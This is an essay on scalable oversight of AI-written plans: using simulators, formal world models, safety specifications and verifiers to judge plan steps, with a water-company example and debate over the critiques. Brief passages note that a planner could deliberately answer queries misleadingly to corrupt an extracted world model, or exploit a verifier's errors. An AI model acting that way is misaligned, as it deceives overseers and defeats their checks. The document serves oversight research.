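# Replacing human judgments about the steps of an AI's plan with simulators and formal world models

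## Steps of a plan that can only be judged by forecasting

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot assess unaided. In one recurring case, an AI system (the planner) proposes a plan consisting of a long series of actions, and a person or public body (the overseer) has to approve or reject it before anyone acts. A common suggestion is to split the plan into steps small enough for people to judge one at a time. Many of these judgments are forecasts of what an action will do, and several research groups want to use simulators, scientific models or mathematical models of the world to make these forecasts instead.

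Take a water company that has to replace a worn stretch of its largest main. The planner gives the company's engineers several hundred pages of valve sequences, dosing tables, schedules and letters to residents. No engineer can hold all of that in mind, so they split it. The plan is acceptable if the works, the river and the customers all stay safe. The works stay safe if a further list of things holds, and so on down a tree, until every remaining item is small enough for one person to give a verdict on it. A verdict on one of these smallest items is a leaf judgment, or leaf for short. Among the leaves are these:

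- Closing the main valve will not burst the pipe.
- The new treatment chemical will not harm fish downstream.
- Residents told to boil their water will do so.

### Where the splitting comes from

Overlapping groups at OpenAI published two papers in 2018 that set out the present form of the idea that people can judge something too big to assess directly by combining judgments about smaller things. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can score an attempt at such a task by looking at it, and waiting years for the outcome is too slow for learning. In the paper's method, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by choosing useful subquestions, giving them to several copies of the AI system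 in training, and combining the answers. The system then learns to imitate the whole team's answers, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round.

Their worked example resembles the water company's problem. A city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system, and the question splits into usefulness, cost and risk. These split further into questions such as how much each design is likely to be used and how often the service will be unavailable. Training an AI on how transit systems actually turned out would be slow, because each new data point would take ten years. Combining the answers also requires value judgments, for instance about which risks the city will accept.

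The experiments in the same paper involve no forecasts. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, one of which was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the problems into smaller questions. The set-up immediately returned the correct answers to the "primitive questions" at the bottom of each tree, such as whether a link runs from one point to another. The system learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers, and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per problem, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that a system can learn from splitting and recombining when correct answers to the primitive questions are always immediately available. Christiano and colleagues caution that the experiments don't show whether people can split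 real tasks. The experiments also provide no evidence about judging "likely usage".

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed following a single branch of the tree. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win, and they narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it. Suppose they dispute a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One names the lemma that contains the first mistake, the other defends the lemma using an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference whose form the judge can check without knowing what the words mean. This may take very little human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that when an efficient debate can decide a question, the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript need grow only with the logarithm of the question's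 size. Experiments have been less encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews trials in which debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled people but not when the debaters were GPT-4, a model now long out of date.

### Checking a leaf on the page, and forecasting

Some steps can be judged from the written text alone. For example, a reader can check whether line 12 of a calculation follows from lines 3 and 7 using only those three lines and the rules of arithmetic, and the answer doesn't depend on events in the outside world.

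Size is a surprisingly small obstacle to checking leaves like that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that no person can digest that much, but a small piece of Lean's code, the kernel, can test every inference against basic logical axioms. About a day later, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the result after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified the statement as well as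 the proof, because a valid proof of a different statement would not have established the hypothesis.

The water company's plan also has leaves of this sort. An engineer can check whether the dosing table multiplies flow by concentration correctly, or whether the plan schedules the emergency tankers to arrive before the valve closes. Other leaves concern present facts that are not in the plan but that someone can go and check, such as the thickness of the pipe wall where a crew has dug down to it. The leaves about the burst pipe, the fish and the boiled water can only be judged by forecasting. Rereading the plan will not settle whether the pipe bursts, for example, because that depends on the water pressure and how the iron responds to it on the day.

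An overseer can split a forecast further, which helps up to a point. "Closing the valve will not burst the pipe" might become the claims that the pressure will peak at 9 bar or less, that the pipe will withstand 12 bar, and that 9 is less than 12. The third claim is arithmetic, but the first two are still forecasts about water and metal. However far the overseer splits them, at least one such forecast will remain, because logic alone cannot derive what will happen from what is written in a plan.

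Irving and colleagues describe the same limit for debate, which works only if the evidence that debaters reveal cannot be a lie. In their example, arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. The engineers reviewing the plan have the same problem, because nobody can yet show them what state the pipe will be in next Tuesday.

Irving and colleagues describe one way to debate a forecast. Suppose the judge has a program that computes a single step of a simulation. Alice announces the state after n steps and after n/2 steps, and Bob picks the half that contains an error. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they keep halving until they disagree about one step, which the judge can compute. A simulation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. But the judge must already have the one-step program, and winning the debate gives no evidence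 that the program behaves like the real pipe. The procedure also fails when the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater can choose the random disturbances so that each step looks plausible but the final state would almost never occur. They left that problem open.

### Why a readable plan is not enough

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes a general objection to human review. It argues that a very capable AI's outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so people cannot tell by inspecting the outputs whether the consequences will be good. In Yudkowsky's example, someone from the thirteenth century who is shown a correct design for an air conditioner will not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical regularities they have not been taught. A reader can therefore fail to foresee a plan's effects even when the plan is complete,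 honest and legible.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that an AI whose actions people can fully foresee must be much weaker than people in that domain. This looks too strong for a water company. An engineer with a sound hydraulic model can work out the pressures that a given valve sequence will cause without being able to find a good sequence among millions, which is much harder. The argument is stronger when a plan relies on a mechanism that its overseers have never heard of, because their models will probably lack it too.

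In 2023, Drexler proposed the open agency model, in which some AI systems generate many candidate plans, separate systems criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small increments under monitoring. It suits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Because other systems have to act on the plans, the descriptions exist outside the system that wrote them, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. These descriptions make it possible to break a plan into steps that can be judged, but the proposal does not include a way for the critics to predict a step's effects, such as what happens to fish.

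David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, combined Drexler's division of roles with formal models of the world. He sketched an early version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* and later noted that its successor, a British research programme named Safeguarded AI, is still an open agency architecture.

### Letting a model make the forecast

The proposal, then, is to let a model do the forecasting. Someone describes the action and the present situation, runs or analyses the model, and reads off what would follow. (Whether this removes the hard judgment, or only moves it to the question of whether the model fits reality, is the main dispute about the idea.) The word "model" covers several different things:

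| Kind of model | What it is | What it could do for the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A program that computes how a system changes over time, from physical equations or from learned patterns | Compute the pressure along the main, moment by moment, as the valve closes |
| Scientific model | A model of a part of the world, fitted to and tested on data | Give the share of fish that die at each concentration of the chemical |
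| Learned world model | A neural network trained to predict what follows from an action | Predict sensor readings across the network after a valve movement, from years of logs |
| Formal world model | A mathematical description precise enough for theorems about what can happen | Support a proof that the pressure stays below a limit for every permitted valve speed |

The kinds overlap. A neural network can serve as a simulator, and a scientific model becomes a formal one once somebody writes it down precisely enough. A theorem about a formal model covers every course of events the model allows, whereas one run of a simulator gives only one. A formal model can also be nondeterministic, which means it allows several possibilities without giving their probabilities. For example, it might allow any number of residents to boil their water, from none to all, and a proof then has to hold for every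 number.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

The most developed version of the proposal is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines as having three parts.

The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It can be anything from a trained black box to hand-written equations, though the paper ranks these options by how much safety each would provide. The model only has to describe enough of the world for the safety question at hand.

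The second part is a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's vocabulary. "The pressure never exceeds the pipe's rating" is a usable specification if the model includes pressure. To specify that the fish come to no harm, someone must first add fish to the model and define "no harm", perhaps as a probability below one in a thousand of losing more than one fish in a hundred. Those two numbers can't be calculated, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the criteria for acceptable risk to come, ideally, from collective deliberation.

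The third part is the verifier, which provides evidence that the AI system, or its output, meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, this evidence is a proof that anyone can check. Without such a proof, it may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges as the computation runs longer.

A verifier needs a world model to check what the system's outputs lead to, which is what the water company cares about. Without one, it can only establish facts about the outputs themselves, for example that a controller never orders the valve to close in under five minutes. The planner can stay a black box. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel: the AI works inside, and people take out only products that come with a proof.

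Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect that bears on the specification, if feasible by allowing for more than can really happen. The verifier cannot confirm this, because its proofs take the model as given. If the river model leaves out the insects that the fish eat, the proof still succeeds. Somebody has to look at the river to judge the model's faithfulness, including whether it contains the actors, options and consequences of the real situation.

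Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is an attempt to build some of this. ARIA's original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA changed this goal because general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that a separate effort to train specialised systems no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now funds general tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application and water and wastewater operations as possible later ones. Outside Britain, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes world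 models with formal guarantees among its research areas. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a program or proof is mathematically correct. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with measurements of the real system. For the valve, verification would show that the simulator solves its pressure equations correctly, or that the theorem about peak pressure follows from the model's assumptions. Validation would mean closing a valve on a real main fitted with pressure loggers and comparing the measured pressure curve with the predicted one. A simulator can pass every verification test and still predict the wrong pressure if its wall thickness comes from a 1962 drawing and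 the pipe has since rusted. The Riemann proof needed no validation because a theorem about prime numbers makes no predictions about a physical system.

A model has been validated only under the conditions in which people have compared its predictions with reality. These conditions are its tested range, and an action is novel if its size, setting or mechanism falls outside that range. If the company has only closed the valve over ten minutes at winter flow, its records offer little direct evidence about closing it in thirty seconds in July.

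A good average score inside the tested range is not enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors elsewhere, such as in the observations fed into it or in how a planner scores its predictions, can still lead to unsafe decisions. The accuracy figure can also mislead, because a network that correctly predicts 999 of 1,000 pressure readings may have missed the spike that breaks the pipe.

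The company's three forecasts differ greatly in how hard they are to validate. Engineers can test the pressure model in an afternoon. The fish model needs at least a season of sampling, and Ammann suggests that in ecology and similar fields, formal methods may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. The obvious test of the forecast about residents would be to send them a practice notice to boil water, but a household that has received one false alarm may well respond differently to the real notice.

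## The objection that a model only moves the judgment

Suppose the water company's simulator predicts that closing the main valve will not burst the pipe. The engineer who has to judge that leaf no longer needs to forecast what the pipe will do, but does need to decide whether to believe the simulator. Some critics of guaranteed safe AI think this leaves the engineer no better off. Their argument, put more formally than they usually put it, has three premises:

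1. A model's verdict on an action is worth only as much as the model's match to reality for that action.
2. If the action is novel, nobody can test that match beforehand.
3. Judging the match without such a test is as hard as judging the action itself.

If this is true, an overseer gains nothing by using a model to judge a novel action. The argument doesn't apply to familiar actions, since a company that has closed the same valve a hundred times can check the simulator against its records. But overseers most need help with actions they have no records of.

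### What has to match

A model's verdict is reliable only if the model matches reality on whatever the decision depends on, so not every mismatch matters. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can rely on a learned world model, proves that an arbitrarily small error in a model's predictions can reverse its ranking of two actions. It also proves that a model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next and still give the exact value of every policy (a rule for choosing actions). In a water network, for example, if two valve speeds really produce pressure peaks of 11.9 and 12.1 bar, an error of 0.3 bar is enough to reverse their order. A model that always sends the surge down the north branch when it really goes south is wrong every time, but this does no harm if the two branches are identical.

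Checks on the model's internal correctness don't measure that kind of match. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote 135 formal models of games. Of these, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. A typical fault was structure that the game did not have, such as an extra level of bidding. A correct planner cannot make up for such a fault, because it uses only the model to compute what is safe.

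The premise about testing is also mostly right. The only way to test a novel action directly is to carry it out, but the test is needed to decide whether to carry it out. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reviews the usual ways of handling conditions that differ from the training data, such as training on randomly varied simulations and continuing to learn after deployment. It concludes that none of them yet provides the formal assurance that high-stakes uses require. Indirect tests are still possible, and much of the dispute is about how much they can establish.

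### Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier do not solve the problem. Their advocates have just "moved it around a bit", on this view, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the advocates spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why anyone thinks it would or wouldn't. Hatfield-Dodds still favours formal verification as one approach among several, and maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs that about a million developers use.

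The talk's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro about machines that synthesise DNA. As Hatfield-Dodds understands it, each machine would have to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. That would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a longer case. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats the essay and the talk as the two most substantial critiques. Dickson argues that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, which biology doesn't have. In Dickson's view, predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered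 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, the simulation would need initial conditions, a detailed description of its starting state. Dickson notes that a Google project took years to map about a millionth of one human brain, and that the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

The water company has the same problem on a smaller scale. The equations for pressure in a pipe are well known, but nobody knows how thick the pipe wall is along every metre of the main.

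Dickson's arguments are strongest against claims of certainty. Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates of how often a bridge or a drone will fail, but objects to calling those estimates guarantees. An overseer judging a leaf often needs much less than a guarantee. If the engineer's unaided forecast is wrong one time in ten and the simulator's is wrong one time in fifty, the simulator is worth using, although someone still has to establish the simulator's error rate.

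Omohundro disputes the DNA example in a comment under Ammann's post, explaining that the proposal never required a machine to work out which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it cannot make anything else. That is far easier to prove, which answers the objection that the proposal needs a thousand years of microbiology. But the complaint that the proposal moves the problem is still partly right, because the board now has to judge what is harmful. The board does at least judge each sequence only once, and every machine can then use the answer.

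### Erring on the safe side

One reply to both critics is that the overseer doesn't need an accurate model of everything. Joar Skalse, who led the drafting of the guaranteed safe AI paper with Dalrymple, argued in forum comments that the model has to predict only the variables the safety specification depends on, and only for outputs the AI might produce. The overseer can also be sure of part of a description without being sure of the whole. Skalse gives the example of a building picked at random from anywhere on Earth. Any particular floor plan has a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

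In the same way, an engineer who can't map the thickness of a pipe wall can assume it is 5 millimetres everywhere if every sample so far has been thicker than 8. If the calculation shows that a pipe this thin would survive, the real one should too. Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and usually for more. It doesn't need complete data on initial conditions, because it can set limits on a quantity instead of giving an exact value.

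Ammann applies this to the virus. The check would pair each protein that the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus into a cell. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. If no pair works, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would err on the safe side, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss DNA that does harm in another way, such as a gene for a toxin, so somebody still has to decide that infection is the right thing to check for.

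*Dual-Frontier* puts the general idea into a formula. Let C be a set of possible worlds, and let J(new) and J(old) be the values of a proposed policy and the current one in a given world. The proposed policy passes if

the smallest value of J(new) − J(old) over all worlds in C is greater than zero.

If the set C contains the real world, a policy that passes is certain to be an improvement, though one that fails may also be good. It is easier to judge correctly that reality lies within a large set than that it fits a single model, but fewer policies pass as the set grows.

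That trade-off is the main weakness of the reply. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic argued that being conservative achieves little, using the example of software with an undiscovered security hole. A model too coarse to distinguish this software from safe software would have to reject both, and then nobody could run any code. A model that can distinguish them probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI it is checking. Hatfield-Dodds, also commenting under Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and informative.

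This is too pessimistic for pipes, because engineers know that a thinner wall is worse and can usually add a safety margin. They may not know whether the treatment chemical is more toxic in warm or cold water, so there may be no obvious safe assumption. Software has almost no margin, since a single wrong character can create a vulnerability. The strength of the reply therefore varies a lot from leaf to leaf.

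### Assumptions that someone can read

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so that a regulator or a member of the public can dispute them. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

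This is a good answer to the suggestion that people should do threat modelling instead, because an engineer who lists what could go wrong with the valve also relies on beliefs about iron and water, and may never write them down. But the claim that no other way could work seems too strong. The company can close the valve a little, look at the gauge, and open it again if the needle jumps. This requires some understanding of the pipe, but much less than a model of the full closure. People have long made risky work safer by going slowly and making sure they could go back. A written list of assumptions is also limited, because readers can strike out a wrong entry much more easily than they can notice a missing one, such as the insects left out of the river model.

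Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This is sensible, but someone has to estimate the probability that the model is wrong, and a novel action has no past results on which to base that estimate.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Ammann wants a monitor to watch the running system and switch to a cautious backup if events differ from the model's predictions. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone believed they already had a guarantee. Ammann's position is consistent if a guarantee means a proof relative to a model, as the paper defines it, though someone who hears only the name could easily expect more.

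### Whether the overseer can get the planner's model

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the critics' point that prediction is difficult. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which it could hardly do without predicting the results of its actions. So if AI systems can be dangerous in this way, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

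This argument shows at most that such a model can exist somewhere, perhaps inside the planner, but the overseer needs to have it. The best reason to think the overseer could get it is a proof by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves.

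Their agent accepts goals consisting of up to n subgoals in sequence. It achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability of success, where δ is the failure rate. To extract the model, one gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one its first action pursues. For example, the choice for a valve-operating agent might be between "the valve sticks at most three times in the next hundred closures" and "it sticks more than three times". A competent agent pursues the more likely goal. Changing the number three until the agent switches goals gives an estimate of how often the valve sticks.

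If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent gets better and as its goals get longer. If an agent has a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the bound on the error is about 0.07 for something that happens half the time, which is good enough for many purposes. For something that happens once in a thousand times, the bound is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so the estimate may not distinguish a rare accident from an impossible one. The agent would have to handle goals of more than 2,200 subgoals to bring that bound below one in a thousand. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may never need to learn some rare transitions, but safety specifications are largely about rare transitions,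 such as a burst main.

The theorem also relies on some strong assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes them fully.
- The probabilities never change, though real pipes rust.
- The agent can get from any state to any other. This fails for irreversible harm, since no sequence of actions leads from a state in which a resident has died back to one in which that resident is alive.
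- The agent pursues goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The experiments suggest that the method tolerates some failures of competence. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model's accuracy, but the model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. In the partly observed case, however, it may be impossible to recover the true probabilities.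 If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy doesn't depend on those probabilities. The unseen thickness of a pipe wall could be a hidden fact of this kind.

Richens and colleagues see their result as a possible answer to the worry that AI systems will outpace people's ability to model the world, and they call for extraction methods that work at larger scale. The overseer faces a further difficulty, because the bound depends on the agent's failure rate in the real environment, which the overseer has to learn by watching the agent succeed and fail. For a novel action there is nothing to watch yet, so the overseer has to judge whether the agent is competent in order to judge whether the model matches reality. A planner that deliberately chose the less likely option when queried would also break the assumption of competence, and the theorem provides no way to detect this.

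### Is judging a model as hard as judging an action?

The weakest premise is that judging the match is as hard as judging the action. This assumes that somebody must assess a separate model from scratch for every action. But if a plan contains 400 valve movements, the engineers can spend a month examining one pressure model and then use it for all 400, and again for next year's plan. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar saving of effort across AI systems, because people can reuse specifications and verification methods, whereas thorough empirical testing has to start again for each new system.

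Engineers can also test the parts of a model separately, which they can't do with a general feeling that the closure will be fine. Perhaps no one has ever closed the valve in thirty seconds in July, but a laboratory can measure how old iron responds to a sudden load, the manufacturer can test the valve on a bench, and other water companies have records of pressure waves in other pipes.

Outsiders can also criticize a written model, which they can't do with a judgment that exists only in an engineer's head. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures, which lets regulators challenge them. Similarly, a hydraulics professor might study the published model and find that it ignores air trapped in a pipe at the top of a hill.

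Skalse uses chess to show how large the difference in difficulty can be. Suppose someone wants to be sure that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers could play against it many times but might miss the winning strategy. Alternatively, one could train a network to predict what the rules allow, estimate how often it is wrong, and prove the claim relative to that network. The network is much easier to check than the chess program because the rules are far simpler than good play. The example also weakens the premise about novelty, since a position new to the program may be ordinary under the rules. Skalse concedes that the program might still target the network's remaining errors.

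Chess is a favorable example for the argument, though, because people invented its rules and can write them all down, which nobody can do for a river. Each of the other advantages also has a drawback. If the pressure model is wrong about the iron, it may be wrong about all 400 valve movements in the same direction, whereas engineers judging them separately would probably make more varied mistakes. Parts that pass their own tests can fail in combination. A water company also has good reason not to publish a model that shows precisely how to burst its main.

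The critic in the discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives the best defence of the premise. Predicting only the variables that matter for safety may be no easier than predicting everything, because almost anything in the world can affect those variables. Whether the fish survive, for example, might depend on the weather, a farmer's fertiliser and a strike at the chemical plant. The critic compares predicting only the safety variables to building a system that predicts the next word only in lower-case scientific papers, which would hardly be easier than building one that works on any text.

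Skalse answered with cases where people already leave most of the world out of their models. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure, given some assumptions, without modelling its users, and an engineer can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. The critic accepted such cases but replied that conventional tools already handle them. The question is whether a new world model could check important outputs that no existing tool can. Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body that could prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and thought AI tools might make it possible fairly soon. Ammann limits the claim to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds wants to see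 a demonstration project and would be happy to lose a bet over it.

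## Turning a step into a question and building the model that answers it

A demonstration project of the kind Hatfield-Dodds asks for would have to start with the overseer rewriting the leaf as a query with a numerical answer. For example, "The new treatment chemical will not harm fish downstream" doesn't specify which fish, how much harm or by when, and a program can't compute an answer without these details. Once the query is written, a person or an AI system has to build a model that can compute the number.

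### The form of the query

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a check that runs before each action of an AI agent. It estimates how likely the action is to cause harm in the present situation, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. With a time limit added, the same form suits most leaves:

P(outcome H within time t | state s, do(action a)) < threshold.

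The word "do" marks the action as something the company makes happen rather than something it merely notices.

In the simplest version of their calculation, the probability of harm combines two factors:

P(H | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H | s′), summed over every state s′ that could follow.

The first factor is a forecast of where the action leads. The second is the probability that the resulting state counts as harm, which is 0 or 1 if the definition of harm is clear. Suppose a model predicts that closing the valve has a 97% chance of doing no damage, a 2.9% chance of leaving a joint that drips, and a 0.1% chance of breaking the pipe open. With the same forecast, the probability of a burst is 0.1% if only an open break counts, but 3% if a dripping joint counts too. Two engineers who disagree about the risk should therefore first check that they mean the same thing by "burst".

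The outcome must also be something that will definitely turn out true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to its design for an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement for that system, but "Red is the best color" is not. The leaf about the pipe also fails, but because it has no time limit, and every iron pipe bursts eventually.

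A worn main might also burst next week if nobody touches the valve. The method in the 2026 paper therefore compares two queries, one in which the system acts and one in which it abstains, and blocks the action if acting raises the log-odds of harm by too much. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On this measure, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about the same as a rise from 30% to 46%, so a water company would probably also want a limit on the probability itself. Bengio and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes abstaining is the conservative option. That may not be true for a worn main, and the company might do better to compare the planned closure with an emergency repair.

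### Closing a valve and seeing it closed

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactual questions in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association questions are about what seeing one thing reveals about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention questions are about what will happen if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Information about associations alone is not enough to answer an intervention question.

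A water company could easily get this wrong. Suppose its logs cover 1,000 valve closures, half of them on days when the pressure was low and half on days when it was high:

| | Closed quickly | Closed slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 9 leaks in 450 closures (2%) | 0 leaks in 50 closures (0%) |
| High pressure | 10 leaks in 50 closures (20%) | 45 leaks in 450 closures (10%) |
| All days | 19 leaks in 500 closures (3.8%) | 45 leaks in 500 closures (9%) |

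Closing the valve quickly was more dangerous than closing it slowly at both pressures. It looks safer in the bottom row only because the operators mostly did it when the pressure was low. If the company closed the valve quickly every day, it could expect leaks in 11% of closures, the average of 2% and 20%. Closing it slowly every day would give 5%. So P(leak | quick) is 3.8%, while P(leak | do(quick)) is 11%.

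In symbols, with z for the pressure, the two quantities are

P(leak | quick) = Σ P(leak | quick, z) × P(z | quick)

P(leak | do(quick)) = Σ P(leak | quick, z) × P(z).

The second formula is right only if nothing besides pressure affected both the operators' choice and the chance of a leak. If they also avoided quick closures on the oldest stretches of pipe, 11% is wrong too. This can't be checked from the logs unless they include the pipe's age, which someone has to think to record. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasizes assumptions like this one, which underlie all causal inferences.

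This matters for AI-written plans because the planner chooses actions for different reasons than the operators did. A world model trained on the logs without the pressure readings would reproduce the 3.8%, and a planner using it would start closing valves quickly on high-pressure days. A causal model avoids this by giving each variable its own equation. To compute do(quick), we delete the equation for how operators usually choose the speed, set the speed to "quick", and leave the other equations unchanged. A physics simulator normally works this way, since the user supplies the valve's movement as an input.

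### What the three leaves lose

Here is one way to rewrite the company's leaves. The numbers are only examples.

| Leaf | Query | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the main valve will not burst the pipe | If the crew closes the valve steadily over ten minutes from 2 a.m. on Tuesday, is the chance that the main loses more than 5 litres a second at any time in the next 24 hours below 1 in 10,000? | A crack that opens three weeks later; rust that the surge shakes loose into people's taps |
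| The new treatment chemical will not harm fish downstream | If the works doses at 2 milligrams per litre, is the chance that more than 1 in 100 trout in the next 3 kilometres die within 30 days below 1 in 1,000? | Other species; trout that survive but don't breed |
| Residents told to boil their water will do so | If the company sends this letter and a text message at 6 p.m., is the chance that fewer than 90% of households boil their drinking water for the next two days below 1 in 20? | Which households are in the other 10%; whether people brush their teeth with tap water |

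The query about the pipe loses the least meaning from the original question. It mainly leaves out slow damage, which the engineers can cover with a longer time limit or a second query. The query about the fish loses more because "harm" covers a lot besides death. To include effects on breeding, for example, someone would have to model breeding. For the residents, a rate of 95% might satisfy the query even if the other 5% included every patient in a care home.

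Rewriting can also reveal steps missing from the leaf. The company can't carry out "residents boil their water". It can only send a notice, so the query has to cover whether the notice arrives and whether people read it. The original wording started with residents who had already been told.

Leaving the outcome in ordinary language can keep more of the original meaning. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, people describe the harmful event in words, the predictor allows for several interpretations, and a dangerous interpretation raises the estimated risk. "Harm to fish" could then include failure to breed even though nobody listed it. But the overseer can't tell exactly which event the probability refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7. They put natural language interpreted by a black-box AI system at level 2 and hand-written specifications of limited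 properties, like the queries in the table, at level 3. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar scale for their ranking of world models.

| Level | World model | Example for the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data | The planner's own opinion that the pipe will hold |
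| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts sensor readings from years of logs |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established scientific models seriously enough | A system that proposes thousands of accounts of how the chemical affects trout |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A hydraulic model, including uncertainty about wall thickness, that engineers have checked line by line |
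| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws | A model of pressure waves in water, derived from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the controller never orders the valve to close in under five minutes |

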